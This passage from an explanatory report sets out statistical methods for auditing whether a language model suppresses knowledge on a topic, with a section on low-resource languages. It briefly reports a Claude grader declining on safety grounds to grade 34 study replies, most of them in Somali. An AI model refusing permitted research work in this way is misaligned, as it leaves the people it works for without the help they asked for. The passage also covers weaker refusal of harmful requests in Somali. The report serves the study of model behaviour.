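Scatter of this size is realistic. The errors in *Predictable Confabulations* were slightly larger in the upper two-thirds of predictions, though in the lowest third their standard deviation was only 0.108. These errors include chance variation from scoring about ten references per topic, as well as differences between models. A curve fitted to one model avoids those differences, so the scatter for a single model is probably smaller. Since scatter was lowest where models recalled little, the auditor should estimate τ from control topics with about the same predicted recall as the suspect topic.

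This estimate must exclude the suspect topics. Pavlou and colleagues warn that a few extreme hospitals can inflate the estimated scatter so much that they no longer stand out. One remedy is to give extreme cases less weight, and another is to decide before the audit how much scatter is tolerable. *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as ‘in control’*, a study of Dutch intensive care units, argues that units inside limits widened for scatter may still differ systematically. Similarly, if some of the control topics assumed to be free of suppression are also suppressed, they will increase τ and make suppression look like ordinary variation.

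Uncertainty in τ and in the curve's prediction can also weaken the result. An estimate of τ from few topics is rough, and with only ten control topics, the p-value should be about 0.01 instead of 0.0023. If the curve's prediction has a standard error of 0.04 at this level of exposure, z changes from −2.8 to −2.6.

### Testing many topics

An auditor who tests enough topics will find a large gap somewhere by chance. Suppose the protest movement is one of 40 suspect topics, and the auditor flags every topic with a p-value below 0.05. Even if the developer suppressed none of them, the auditor should expect two false alarms, and the chance of at least one is 87 per cent if the tests are independent.

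The strictest common remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 40 topics, a p-value must be below 0.05/40 = 0.00125, so the protest movement's p-value of 0.0023 is too high. The correction keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5 per cent, but Pavlou and colleagues consider it too conservative for large numbers of tests because it misses too many real outliers.

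The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the *false discovery rate*, which is the average share of flagged topics that are false alarms. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to pick out documents that a model was probably trained on. For m topics and a chosen rate q, it works as follows:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
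2. Compare the smallest with q/m, the next with 2q/m, and so on, so that the threshold for the p-value in place r is rq/m.
3. Find the last p-value in the list that is at or below its threshold, and flag that topic and every topic before it.

If 0.0023 is the smallest of the 40 p-values, it is below the threshold for a 10 per cent rate (0.10/40 = 0.0025) but above the threshold for a 5 per cent rate (0.00125). The outcome also depends on the other topics' p-values. If the second-smallest were 0.0024, it would be below its own 5 per cent threshold of 0.0025, and the procedure would flag both topics.

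A 10 per cent false discovery rate means that, averaged over many audits, 10 per cent of flagged topics are false alarms. It doesn't mean that a topic flagged in a particular audit has a 90 per cent chance of being suppressed. If a developer has suppressed nothing, every flagged topic is a false alarm, though the procedure will flag something in no more than about 10 per cent of such audits.

The guarantee holds if the p-values are independent or positively dependent in a certain technical sense. Dobriban (2026), in *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR*, presents a proof by GPT-5.6 Pro that the guarantee can fail for correlated two-sided tests. In the counterexample, the target rate was 1 per cent and the actual rate was above 1.04 per cent, so the failure was small. The guarantee still holds for one-sided tests with non-negative correlations, which suit most audits.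 An auditor who can't rule out other kinds of dependence can divide q by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which is about 4.3 for 40 topics. The smallest p-value would then have to be below 0.0006.

Comparing several models causes the same problem. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models and compared every pair at the 5 per cent level. At least one pair appeared to differ in 19 per cent of the simulations. In a real comparison of six models on 1,497 questions, five of the 15 pairs differed at that level, but only three still did after a correction for multiple comparisons. An auditor who tests 40 topics in four models has run 160 tests and should count them all, including those that found nothing.

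### Confirming a result on fresh questions

Picking the worst of 40 topics is an exploratory search. The worst topic tends to be one where chance also lowered the model's score, so its measured gap is probably larger than the real one. To confirm the result, the auditor should write new questions on the flagged topic and test the model again, using the same curve and a threshold set in advance. This second test covers only one topic, so it needs no correction for the other 39.

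In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) applied this two-stage approach to the errors of Claude Haiku 4.5. The model had to find codes in documents full of tables and answered 102 of 160 questions correctly. They looked for patterns in the errors on half of the questions and checked them on the other half. In the strongest pattern, the error rate was higher on questions that needed a longer chain of lookups, by 67 percentage points in the first half and 48 in the second. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure selected two patterns at a false discovery rate of 5 per cent and six at 10 per cent, and all of them were confirmed in the second half.

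To measure false alarms, the researchers shuffled the errors among the questions 50,000 times, which removed any real pattern. At a 10 per cent rate, the procedure selected at least one pattern in 5.4 per cent of the shuffles, and 1.4 per cent produced a pattern that also passed the check on the second half.

Testing with fresh questions helps rule out luck, but it doesn't correct a poor estimate of exposure. If a shared name has inflated the count, the model will fall short of the curve on the new questions too. Confirmation should therefore also include the second measure of exposure and, if possible, new control topics.

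### How many questions an audit needs

The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects a real effect of a given size. To detect a change in a rate from p₀ to p₁, the number of independent questions needed is roughly

**n = [(z_α√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²**

Here z_α is 1.645 for a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level, and z_β is 0.84 for 80 per cent power. If a model is expected to abstain on 30 per cent of questions but actually abstains on 45 per cent, n is about 61. This calculation treats the 30 per cent as known. If the auditor estimates it from an equal number of control questions, each group needs about 128 questions.

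If the abstention rates of ordinary topics vary by 6 percentage points around their predictions, an auditor would need several thousand questions on a single topic to have the same power. If the questions are spread over ten suspect topics instead, 68 in total are enough to detect an average rise in abstention from 30 to 45 per cent.

Small audits can miss large effects. Repantis and colleagues simulated their own procedure with 80 questions in each half and a pattern that raised the error rate by 15 percentage points. They confirmed the pattern only 8.7 per cent of the time, and the difference had to be about 36 points for them to confirm it 80 per cent of the time. An auditor who finds no significant gap should therefore report the smallest gap the audit could reliably have detected. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, can do such calculations.

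### Regression and matched pairs

Logistic regression is useful when the suspect questions vary widely in exposure and type. The auditor adds a term for suspect questions to the recall curve:

**P(correct) = σ(a + b log₁₀ E + d + t + s)**

The term s applies only to suspect questions, and is negative if the model does worse on them than the rest of the formula predicts. If the predicted accuracy is 55 per cent and the model scores 30 per cent, s is −1.05, which means that the odds of a correct answer are about a third of the predicted odds. The suspect questions can be included in the fit because s absorbs their average shortfall. They may still affect the slope b, so the auditor should check that b is similar without them.

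The method assumes that exposure affects recall in the same way for suspect and control questions. It also needs to allow for scatter, and can do so with a *random effect*, an extra term for each topic that varies around zero. Pavlou and colleagues describe a simpler version made up of a constant, the log-odds of the predicted probability multiplied by a coefficient, and a random effect for each hospital. It pulls the estimates for small hospitals towards the average, since their results are more likely to be due to chance. With only one suspect topic, a regression can't separate s from that topic's ordinary scatter, so the auditor has to compare s with the spread of the random effects among the controls.

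Matched pairs are better when the auditor doubts the shape of the curve. Each suspect question gets its own control question. *McNemar's test* then uses only the pairs in which the model answered one question correctly and the other incorrectly:

**z = (B − C) / √(B + C)**

B is the number of pairs in which only the control answer was correct, and C is the number in which only the suspect answer was correct. Suppose the model correctly answers 33 of 60 control questions and 18 of the 60 suspect questions paired with them, with both answers correct in 12 pairs. Then B = 21, C = 6 and z = 15/√27 = 2.9. An exact calculation gives a one-sided p-value of 0.003.

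The test assumes that, without suppression, the model is equally likely to fail on either question in a mixed pair, and that the pairs are independent. If all 60 suspect questions are about one movement, the pairs are not independent, because chance variation in how well the model knows that movement affects all of them, and the p-value is too small. The design works best with many subjects, such as one question about each of 60 dissidents, each paired with a question about a different person.

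### Comparing one model with others

*Difference-in-differences* tests whether the gap between suspect and control questions is larger in the audited model than in the reference models. Suppose the audited model refuses 40 per cent of suspect questions and 10 per cent of controls, while the reference models refuse 12 and 8 per cent. The estimate is

**(40 − 10) − (12 − 8) = 26 percentage points**

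Subtracting the controls removes the model's general caution, and subtracting the reference models' gap removes whatever makes the suspect questions harder or more sensitive for every model. Researchers have used this design to study authoritarian control of information. It suits audits where exposure is hard to measure but reference models from several countries are available.

The method assumes that, without suppression, the gap would be the same size in the audited model as in the reference models. This assumption can fail if the audited model is more cautious in general. Suppose the reference models refuse 20 per cent of suspect questions and 10 per cent of controls, and the audited model refuses both twice as often, at 40 and 20 per cent. The estimate is then 10 points, even though the model does not single out the suspect questions. Repeating the calculation with log-odds or the logarithms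 of the rates helps expose this problem. In this example, using the logarithms of the rates gives an estimate of zero.

Because all the models answer the same questions, the auditor should calculate differences question by question. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that this reduces the variance of the estimated difference by a third if the models' scores have a correlation of 0.5. Even then, detecting a three-percentage-point difference between two models takes about 969 questions.

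### Comparing groups of models

When an auditor tests whether models from one country abstain more than models from elsewhere, the number of models limits the test, however many questions they answer. In a *randomisation test*, the auditor keeps each model's result but reassigns the country labels in every possible way. The p-value is the share of assignments that give a difference at least as large as the real one. With four models in each group, there are 70 possible assignments. One is the real assignment, so p can't be lower than 1/70, or about 0.014.

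In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave personality and moral questionnaires to three models from China and six from elsewhere. The Chinese models gave no valid answer to 26 per cent of items, compared with 7 per cent for the others, and had the three highest individual rates. There are 84 ways to choose three models from nine, and no other choice gives as large a difference, so p is 1/84, or 0.012.

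But this assumes that every assignment of labels would be equally likely if country made no difference, which may not hold when several models come from the same developer. The six models from elsewhere all came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Averaging each developer's models leaves three Chinese developers and three others, which gives 20 possible assignments and a p-value of 0.05. Shao and colleagues treat their comparison as exploratory, partly because the groups were small. Their results also concern questionnaires about the models themselves, where leaving an item blank may be reasonable.

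Shuffling labels among topics, instead of among models, tests whether one model treats a topic unusually. If the suspect topic has a larger shortfall than all 39 control topics, the p-value is 1/40, or 0.025. The test needs no formula for how shortfalls vary across topics, but it assumes that if the model treated all the topics alike, the suspect topic would be no more likely than any other to have the largest shortfall.

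### Differential item functioning

If answers from dozens of models are available, an auditor can look for individual questions that are unusually hard for one group. *Differential item functioning*, a method from educational testing, tests whether models of equal ability have different chances of answering the same question correctly. One common formula for that chance is

**P(correct) = σ(k(θ − h))**

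where θ is the model's ability, h is the question's difficulty, and k is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A question functions differently if it needs a different h or k for different groups.

The Mantel–Haenszel test does this without fitting the formula. It sorts the models into bands of similar ability and compares the groups within each band. In each band, let A and B be the numbers of Chinese models that answer correctly and incorrectly, C and D the same numbers for other models, and N the total. The combined odds ratio is

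**Σ(AD/N) / Σ(BC/N)**

A value of 1 means no difference. Suppose each of two bands contains five Chinese models and five others. In the weaker band, one Chinese model and three others correctly name the winner of the 2010 Nobel Peace Prize. In the stronger band, two Chinese models and four others do. The ratio is (0.2 + 0.2)/(1.2 + 1.2) = 0.17, so a Chinese model's odds of answering correctly are about a sixth of the odds for another model of the same ability. With only 20 models, the difference could still be due to chance.

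The method assumes that the ability score measures the ability the question requires. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where this assumption apparently failed. The researchers compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models on 398 harmful requests from a test called HarmBench. When they matched the models on overall refusal score, 13 requests appeared to function differently for the two companies' models. HarmBench mixes direct requests, requests set in longer scenarios and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. When the researchers matched the models separately within each type, only one request still stood out, apparently because the overall score had mixed several behaviours. They caution that the separate scores may also have hidden some real differences, because they calculated those scores from the same requests they were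 testing.

An auditor should therefore calculate ability only from control questions, and choose controls that require similar knowledge. If the ability score comes from general trivia, Chinese models may appear to do unusually well on Chinese geography or badly on American sport, even without suppression. The same method can show whether a translated question is harder in one language than in another.

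### Questions, answers and models that are not independent

All these tests become overconfident if they count related results as separate evidence. The most common case is several questions about one person. A model that can't identify the person will probably fail on all of them. For groups of m questions whose results have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the count is larger than the basic test assumes by a factor of

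**1 + (m − 1)ρ**

If the 60 questions cover 12 people, with five questions each and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 2.2. The 60 questions are then equivalent to about 27 independent ones, and the basic z falls from −3.9 to −2.6. Topic scatter has the same effect on a larger scale. A τ of 0.15 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.09 between answers on the same topic, but that correlation applies to every pair among the 60 questions. If each control topic also has 12 people with five questions each, the estimate of τ already includes the effect of repeated questions about one person, so correcting for it separately would count it twice.

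Miller's *clustered standard error* makes the correction directly from the data:

**SE² = SE₀² + (1/n²) Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)**

SE₀ is the usual standard error, s is the score on a question, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions in the same cluster. If answers to questions about one person tend to be right or wrong together, the sum is positive and the standard error grows. On real tests of Anthropic's models, Miller found that the clustered standard error was between 1.1 and 3.05 times the usual one. In simulations by Mandujano Reyes, it averaged between 1.4 and 2.1 times the usual one. The correction needs many clusters, so it works for questions about 60 dissidents but not for questions about a single topic.

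The auditor can instead use resampling, which means repeatedly drawing whole clusters at random from the data, allowing repeats, and measuring how much the result varies. *evalci* does this automatically. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) treats all paraphrases of a question as one cluster, because a model that fails on one wording will often fail on the others.

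Repeated answers to one question also form a cluster, so the auditor should average them into a single score for that question before testing. Miller calculated that if the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, two answers per question reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half. No number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions. Miller advises against lowering the setting that controls randomness in a model's answers just to make the results more stable. Doing so changes the behaviour under test and can increase the variation between questions.

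The way an auditor runs the questions can also link their results. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) repeatedly asked small models multiple-choice questions. When every question in a run used the same random seed, the number that starts the program's random choices, the model tended to choose the same answer letters throughout that run. Using the same worked examples in the prompt for every question in a run also linked the results. Ali detected no such links in 12 sets of runs where each answer had its own seed. An auditor should therefore use a separate seed for each answer. If a forced-answer pass includes worked examples, they should be the same for the suspect and control questions.

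Finally, models share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent expected by chance. In a set of 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for shared companies and designs.

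A few closely related models can create a false pattern. Ali found that 24 models succeeded and failed together slightly more often than differences in overall skill would explain. The excess was no longer significant when Ali kept only one model from each group of close relatives. This is another reason to treat closely related reference models as one.

### What each pattern of results supports

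The table assumes that the auditor has allowed for scatter, dependence and the number of tests, except where it says otherwise.

| Result | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|
| A gap is significant in the basic test but not after allowing for scatter | The topic is no further from the curve than ordinary topics can be. Suppression remains possible. |
| A gap is the largest of many and has not been retested | The topic is a candidate for a second test with fresh questions. |
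| A gap recurs on fresh questions but disappears with a second measure of exposure | The first measure probably overstated exposure, unless the second measure is low because someone removed the text. |
| A gap recurs with fresh questions, matched controls and both measures, and unrelated reference models answer normally | Luck and ordinary obscurity are poor explanations. Filtered training text, unlearning, post-training and an outside filter all remain possible. |
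| The audited model and unrelated reference models all fall short | The questions are harder than their exposure suggests, or all the developers lacked the same text. |
| Abstentions are too frequent, but correct answers are as frequent as expected | The model is replacing wrong answers with abstentions. It is more cautious on this topic, but there is no sign that it is withholding correct answers. |
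| Correct answers are too rare, but abstentions are as frequent as expected | The model is giving more wrong answers than expected. The auditor should check whether they repeat official claims or avoid the main point. |
| Models from one country differ from the rest, but they come from only a few developers | The difference is exploratory and can't be attributed to the country. |
| There is no significant gap, and the test had high power | Suppression large enough for the test to detect is unlikely. Smaller effects remain possible. |
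| There is no significant gap, and the test had low power | The audit provides little evidence either way. |

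## Auditing in low-resource languages

Suppose a model correctly answers 80 per cent of English questions about a Nigerian protest movement, but only 30 per cent of the same questions in Hausa. The model may do just as badly in Hausa on Nigerian rivers and football clubs, which would suggest that it recalls less in Hausa generally. An auditor who relied on an expected recall curve fitted to English questions would see only a gap of about 50 percentage points, and might suspect that the developer had suppressed the subject in Hausa.

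Hausa is a *low-resource language*, meaning that little text in it is available for training. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) tested models in Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Nigerian Pidgin. Tens of millions of people speak these languages, but their Wikipedia editions have only a tenth to a thousandth as many articles as those of better-documented languages with similar numbers of speakers. An English curve predicts too many correct answers in such languages, for several reasons unrelated to suppression.

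### Why recall changes with the language

A model encounters facts less often in languages with less training text. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how exposure relates to recall, using a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and 1,197 facts, each phrased as a question in 12 languages. For each language, they counted the training documents that contained both the subject and the answer as written in that language. The count that best separated the facts the model recalled from those it missed was 108 documents in English, 483 in Greek and 3,485 in Arabic.

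These thresholds are rough, especially for languages written in the Latin alphabet, where they ranged from 12 for Spanish to 3,068 for Turkish. Names such as "Paris" are spelled the same way in several of these languages, so the counts mix the languages.

A model can sometimes use a fact in one language that it learned in another. In Arabic, the OLMo model recalled 209 facts that fell below the threshold, and Liu and colleagues trace most such cases to plentiful English text about the same facts. But this transfer was limited and mainly helped with questions that have few possible answers, such as which continent a place is on. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses. A model could therefore learn from English news reports that a dissident went to prison and still fail to answer a question about it in Arabic.

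The model may also misread the question. *AfrIFact* is a fact-checking test that can supply the evidence, so the model can answer by reading rather than from memory. *AfrIFact* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 27B, when given evidence for health claims, scored 84 to 89 in English and 73 to 78 in Swahili, but only about 38 in Yoruba.

### Abstention habits differ too

A model may profess ignorance more often in one language than in another, even when it is equally ignorant in both. Aijaz and colleagues measured how often five models professed ignorance when asked for facts about Arab culture that they did not know. Llama 3.1 8B did so for 51.5 per cent of those facts in Arabic and 5.0 per cent in English. The rate was higher in Arabic for all five models, but the gap varied, from 70.1 per cent in Arabic and 21.4 per cent in English for Qwen3.6 35B to 4.7 and 0.1 per cent for Gemma 4 31B.

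The rate for a single answer is lower than these figures, because a fact counted if the model professed ignorance in any of eight answers. The researchers also identified such answers with a list of 13 phrases in the two languages, which could explain part of the gap if the list covers Arabic better than English, but a tenfold difference within one model is hard to attribute to the list alone. Arabic isn't a low-resource language, so an auditor can't assume that a model abstains equally often in two languages just because both have plenty of text.

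If a model abstains more often in one language than in another on questions it can't answer, the difference can easily look like censorship. Suppose a model would get 90 per cent of a set of obscure questions wrong in both Arabic and English, and it abstains on half of the questions it would get wrong in Arabic but on only 5 per cent of those in English. Even if it never abstains on a question it can answer, it will abstain on 45 per cent of the whole set in Arabic and 4.5 per cent in English.

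Models may also be worse at choosing when to abstain in low-resource languages. *CausalAbstain* (Sun, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models abstained on the multiple-choice questions they would have got wrong and answered the rest. When GPT-4o wrote out extra information first, it correctly chose whether to abstain 83 per cent of the time in Italian and 60 per cent in Telugu.

Developers often adapt an existing model to a language by training it further, which can change how often it abstains in that language. In *More Capable, Less Faithful*, Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026) translated 313 solvable mathematics problems and 1,102 unsolvable variants from English into French and Greek, and told models they could say a problem was unsolvable. Llama 3.1 8B did so most often in English, while versions adapted to French and Greek each did so most often in the language they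 were adapted to. Both adapted versions correctly identified more of the unsolvable problems in their new language, but they also wrongly labeled more of the solvable ones unsolvable.

These results come from mathematics problems and may not carry over to factual questions. But they give an auditor a reason not to treat a high abstention rate in a national-language model as a sign of political training.

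### Questions that change in translation

Translation can make some questions harder and others easier, even when the correct answer stays the same. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, looked for such changes in two translated tests. MGSM has arithmetic problems in 11 languages, and Global MMLU has multiple-choice questions in seven languages on subjects such as medicine, business and the humanities. About 100 models took each test.

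The researchers estimated how hard each question was in each language. To allow for some languages being harder overall, they aligned the difficulty scales using the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages. They then tested the other questions for differential item functioning relative to English.

On average, 48.3 per cent of the MGSM questions tested and 31.8 per cent of the MMLU questions had become significantly harder or easier. For MMLU, the figure ranged from 21 per cent in Spanish to 69 per cent in Swahili. Where difficulty had changed, the chance of a correct answer typically shifted by about 38 percentage points.

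The percentages leave out the most stable questions, which the researchers used to align the scales. Counting all of those as unchanged lowers the MGSM figure from 48 to about 36 per cent. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and larger ones may handle translation better. Even so, nobody has a political motive to suppress arithmetic, so large differences between languages must be common without suppression.

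An auditor should account for these differences in the null hypothesis, the result expected if there is no suppression. In the Hausa example, the null hypothesis is that the model's accuracy drops as much from English to Hausa on questions about the protest movement as it does on matched control questions. A test that assumes equal accuracy in both languages would flag almost any subject in Hausa.

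The auditor should also estimate the ordinary scatter between topics (τ) from controls in the same language, since it may be larger in Hausa than in English. Asking more questions helps if translation affects each one separately, because the effects partly cancel out, but not if every question contains the same badly translated name.

### Crossing facts with languages

To separate these causes, an auditor can ask about both local and widely known facts, in both English and the local language. Afolabi and colleagues used a design of this kind. Native speakers at a Nigerian university wrote 100 questions about population and health statistics in the four Nigerian languages and translated them into English. The researchers then asked eight models the same questions about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, with separate answers for each country from official statistics. The average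 shares of correct answers in English and Yoruba were:

| Language of the question | United States | United Kingdom | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.2% | 49.2% | 20.1% |
| Yoruba | 26.6% | 27.5% | 11.2% |

The English row, which involves no translation, shows that the models could recall much less about Nigeria than about the United States or the United Kingdom. Asking in Yoruba lowered accuracy by 22 to 24 percentage points for the United States and the United Kingdom but by only 9 for Nigeria, because the models had fewer correct answers to lose. The proportional drop was similar, with the models keeping between 53 and 56 per cent of their English accuracy for each country.

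If an audited model behaves in the same way, the auditor can multiply its English accuracy on the suspect questions by the proportion of accuracy it keeps on the controls in the local language. This proportion has to come from the audited model itself, because some models lose much more accuracy than others. On the Nigerian questions, Claude Opus 5 scored 28 per cent in English and 24 per cent in Yoruba, whereas Mistral Large 3 fell from 17 to 2 per cent. The loss also varied between languages. In Nigerian Pidgin, which is based on English, accuracy fell by less than 3 points on average, even though the Pidgin Wikipedia has only about 1,600 articles.

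The researchers also kept the questions in the Nigerian languages but asked for answers in English. Average accuracy changed by less than 2 points in every language, so difficulty writing in those languages explains little of the shortfall. They conclude that a model that fails in Yoruba doesn't know the fact. That conclusion is too strong, because the model also had to understand the Yoruba question and connect it with something it may have learned in English.

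An auditor can add a further check by supplying a passage that contains the answer. The likely causes then give different results:

| Cause | Widely known facts | Unsuspected local facts | With the answer in a supplied passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little text about the region | Correct in both languages | Missed in both | Correct in both |
| Facts do not carry over from English | Missed more often in the local language | Missed more often in the local language | Correct in both |
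| The model misreads the local language | Missed more often in the local language | Missed more often in the local language | Still missed in the local language |
| The model is more cautious in the local language | More abstentions in the local language | More abstentions in the local language | Fewer abstentions |

In practice several causes usually apply at once, so the results will be less tidy than this.

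Whether models mainly lack a fact or mainly have trouble using it in the local language depends on the type of fact. *Afri-MCQA* (2026) tested models on 7,500 question-and-answer pairs about everyday culture in 15 African languages and found large performance gaps between the local languages and English. Afolabi and colleagues suggest that models have learned much of this cultural material but have trouble using it in the local language, whereas they mostly lack official statistics in any language.

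They also tested Claude Opus 5 in English on 6,689 questions about all 54 African countries. It correctly answered 97.7 per cent of the politics questions and 95.8 per cent of the culture questions, but only 26.0 per cent of the statistics questions. The researchers suspect that the statistics are hard to learn because they mostly appear in tables in PDF reports.

This matters for choosing controls, because a fact about a poorly documented country isn't necessarily obscure, at least in English. An auditor who used questions about fertility rates to set the baseline for questions about opposition leaders would expect such low scores that almost any amount of suppression would look normal.

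### Safety refusals are not knowledge gaps

Several multilingual studies measure how often models refuse dangerous or offensive requests. These refusal rates are weak evidence of what a model can recall, because a model can refuse to explain how to build a bomb whether or not it has learned how. The studies do show how refusal rates vary between languages and how easily an auditor can mistake a confused response for a cautious one.

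The largest of these studies is *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, which Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026. They collected more than 700,000 replies from 15 models to sensitive statements and questions in 13 languages. They called outright refusals "hard moderation" and evasive, incomplete or misleading replies "soft moderation". German had the highest rate of hard moderation, at 13.3 per cent. Zulu had the highest rate of soft moderation, at 24.9 per cent, compared with 14.3 per cent for German.

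The researchers speculate that the gap in soft moderation comes from either incomplete training data or intentional bias, but their design can't separate the two. Soft moderation includes irrelevant replies, requests for clarification and false statements, all of which a model might also produce if it didn't understand Zulu. The prompts were also translated with different tools, Google Translate for Zulu and DeepL for German, although native speakers reviewed the translations. The researchers could have learned more by also asking harmless questions in both languages, such as questions about cooking. If the models were just as evasive about these in Zulu, the sensitive subjects would not be the cause.

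Dahir (2026), in *SomaliBench Eval*, included a control of this kind. Dahir gave four small models the same 100 harmful requests in English and Somali, and later gave them 50 harmless requests in Somali. The "unclear" column below counts replies that were incoherent, off-topic or in the wrong language:

| Model | Harmful requests refused, English | Harmful requests refused, Somali | Unclear replies to harmful requests, Somali | On-topic replies to harmless requests, Somali |
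|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 60% | 30% | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96% | 25% | 71% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 7% | 81% | 6% |
| Aya 23 8B | 83% | 5% | 91% | 22% |

All four models refused harmful requests significantly less often in Somali by McNemar's test, but they complied with only 4 to 12 per cent of those requests and mostly produced text that nobody could classify. The lower refusal rates therefore don't show that the models were willing to help. Three of the four could rarely stay on topic in Somali even when the request was harmless, which explains the unclassifiable text.

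Aya 23 also declined 34 per cent of the harmless Somali requests but only 5 per cent of the harmful ones. Its Somali refusals therefore seem to have depended little on what was requested, although Dahir graded the harmless set by hand and used Claude to grade most of the harmful set. If an auditor had asked Aya only about Somali politics, a refusal rate of 34 per cent could have looked like censorship.

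An audit in a low-resource language therefore needs a code for unclear replies in addition to the usual five. The auditor should also check whether suppression is weaker in that language. A model whose refusal training carries over poorly might answer a question in Somali that it has learned to decline in English, if its Somali is good enough.

### How grading creates false ignorance

A model can also appear ignorant because the grader doesn't recognise a correct answer. In a pilot with 200 facts, Aijaz and colleagues first used an answer key that was only in Arabic, and counted only 6 facts (3 per cent) as known in English. After they added alternative names, the count rose to 30 (15 per cent), although the model's knowledge had not changed.

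Many of the alternative names came from Wikipedia's links between language editions and from its redirects, which lead readers from one spelling of a title to another. A language model supplied names for answers that Wikipedia didn't cover. For Arabic, the grader also had to ignore vowel marks and treat variant forms of some letters as the same.

Errors like these do the most damage when they are more common in one language than another. Suppose a model answers 60 per cent of questions correctly in both English and Yoruba, but the grader rejects 5 per cent of the correct English answers and 25 per cent of the correct Yoruba ones. The measured scores are 57 and 45 per cent, a gap of 12 points that comes entirely from the grading.

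A language model grader doesn't solve the problem if it reads Yoruba poorly. Afolabi and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 to grade every language, including its own answers, and left human checks for later work. In Dahir's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to grade 34 of the 800 replies on safety grounds, 22 of them in Somali. Dahir graded them by hand. If an auditor leaves such replies out, the missing data will be concentrated in the language and subjects under suspicion.

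A native speaker should therefore check a sample of answers to both suspect and control questions in each language. The sample should include many answers that the grader marked wrong. If the grader rejects correct answers more often on the suspect subject, the auditor should fix the answer key and regrade everything before testing for a gap.

### Fitting a baseline for each language

The auditor can now fit a separate recall curve to the control questions in each language. Because a model may have learned a fact from local or English text, the curve should include both:

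**P(correct) = σ(a + b₁ log₁₀(1 + E_local) + b₂ log₁₀(1 + E_English) + d + t)**

E_local and E_English are the numbers of passages that state the fact in each language, and adding 1 allows for a count of zero. The slope b₁ measures how strongly recall depends on local-language text, and b₂ measures how much English text improves recall when the model answers in the local language. The other terms work as before, except that the term a also reflects the model's general competence in the local language.

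Suppose the fit for Hausa gives a = −3.5, b₁ = 0.8 and b₂ = 0.5, with d and t at zero. A fact with 9 Hausa passages and 9,999 English ones has z = −3.5 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = −0.7, which gives a 33 per cent chance of a correct answer. If the model's English curve has a constant of −3 and a slope of 1.2, that curve gives an 86 per cent chance for the same fact. On 40 such questions, the English curve predicts about 34 correct answers and the Hausa curve about 13. If the model gets 12 right in Hausa, its score is far below the English prediction but close to the Hausa one.

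Native speakers should write the controls in the local language first, as they did for *NaijaFacts*, because questions translated from English can sound unnatural. The controls should have the same exposure as the suspect questions in both languages. If there are too few well-matched subjects to estimate two slopes, the auditor can group the controls into broad bands of local and English exposure and compare suspect questions only with controls in the same band.

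Abstention also needs a separate curve for each language. The forced-answer pass needs controls in the same language, because an instruction can have a much larger effect in one language than in another. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues compared the Greek-adapted model's written verdicts on unsolvable problems with a prediction from its internal activity. When they told the model that it could call a problem unsolvable, agreement between the two rose from 27 to 56 per cent in Greek, but only from 38 to 41 per cent in English.

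### Signs of suppression in one language

To return to the protest movement, suppose the auditor has matched it with controls on other Nigerian political movements and gets these results:

| Questions | Correct, English | Correct, Hausa | Wrong, Hausa | Abstained, Hausa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 80% | 65% | 20% | 15% |
| Suspect movement | 80% | 30% | 10% | 60% |

The model can read Hausa and recall political facts in it, since it answers most of the controls. It can also recall the facts about the suspect movement, since it gives them in English. Yet in Hausa it scores 35 percentage points lower on questions about the movement than on the controls, and abstentions more than account for the shortfall. This pattern would suggest suppression in Hausa. If the controls had also scored about 30 per cent in Hausa, with similar abstention rates, there would be no unexplained gap. Audits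 that compare Chinese with English prompts on political subjects need the same kind of controls.

Before drawing a conclusion, the auditor should repeat the suspect questions with the movement's other names, and with a description instead of the name, in case the Hausa translation is wrong or ambiguous. It also helps to ask in a third language, such as Yoruba. If the model answers there but still abstains in Hausa, a general weakness outside English can't explain the result. The case for suppression is stronger if the forced-answer pass produces far more correct Hausa answers about the suspect movement than about the controls the model abstained on. The model would then have the facts and enough Hausa to state them, but would withhold them mainly on one subject.

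## Checking whether the missing knowledge is stored in the model

In the Hausa example, the English answers show that the model has the facts it fails to state in Hausa. Auditors often don't have this kind of evidence. If a model does badly on a subject in every language, it may never have learned the facts, even if the web contains a lot about them.

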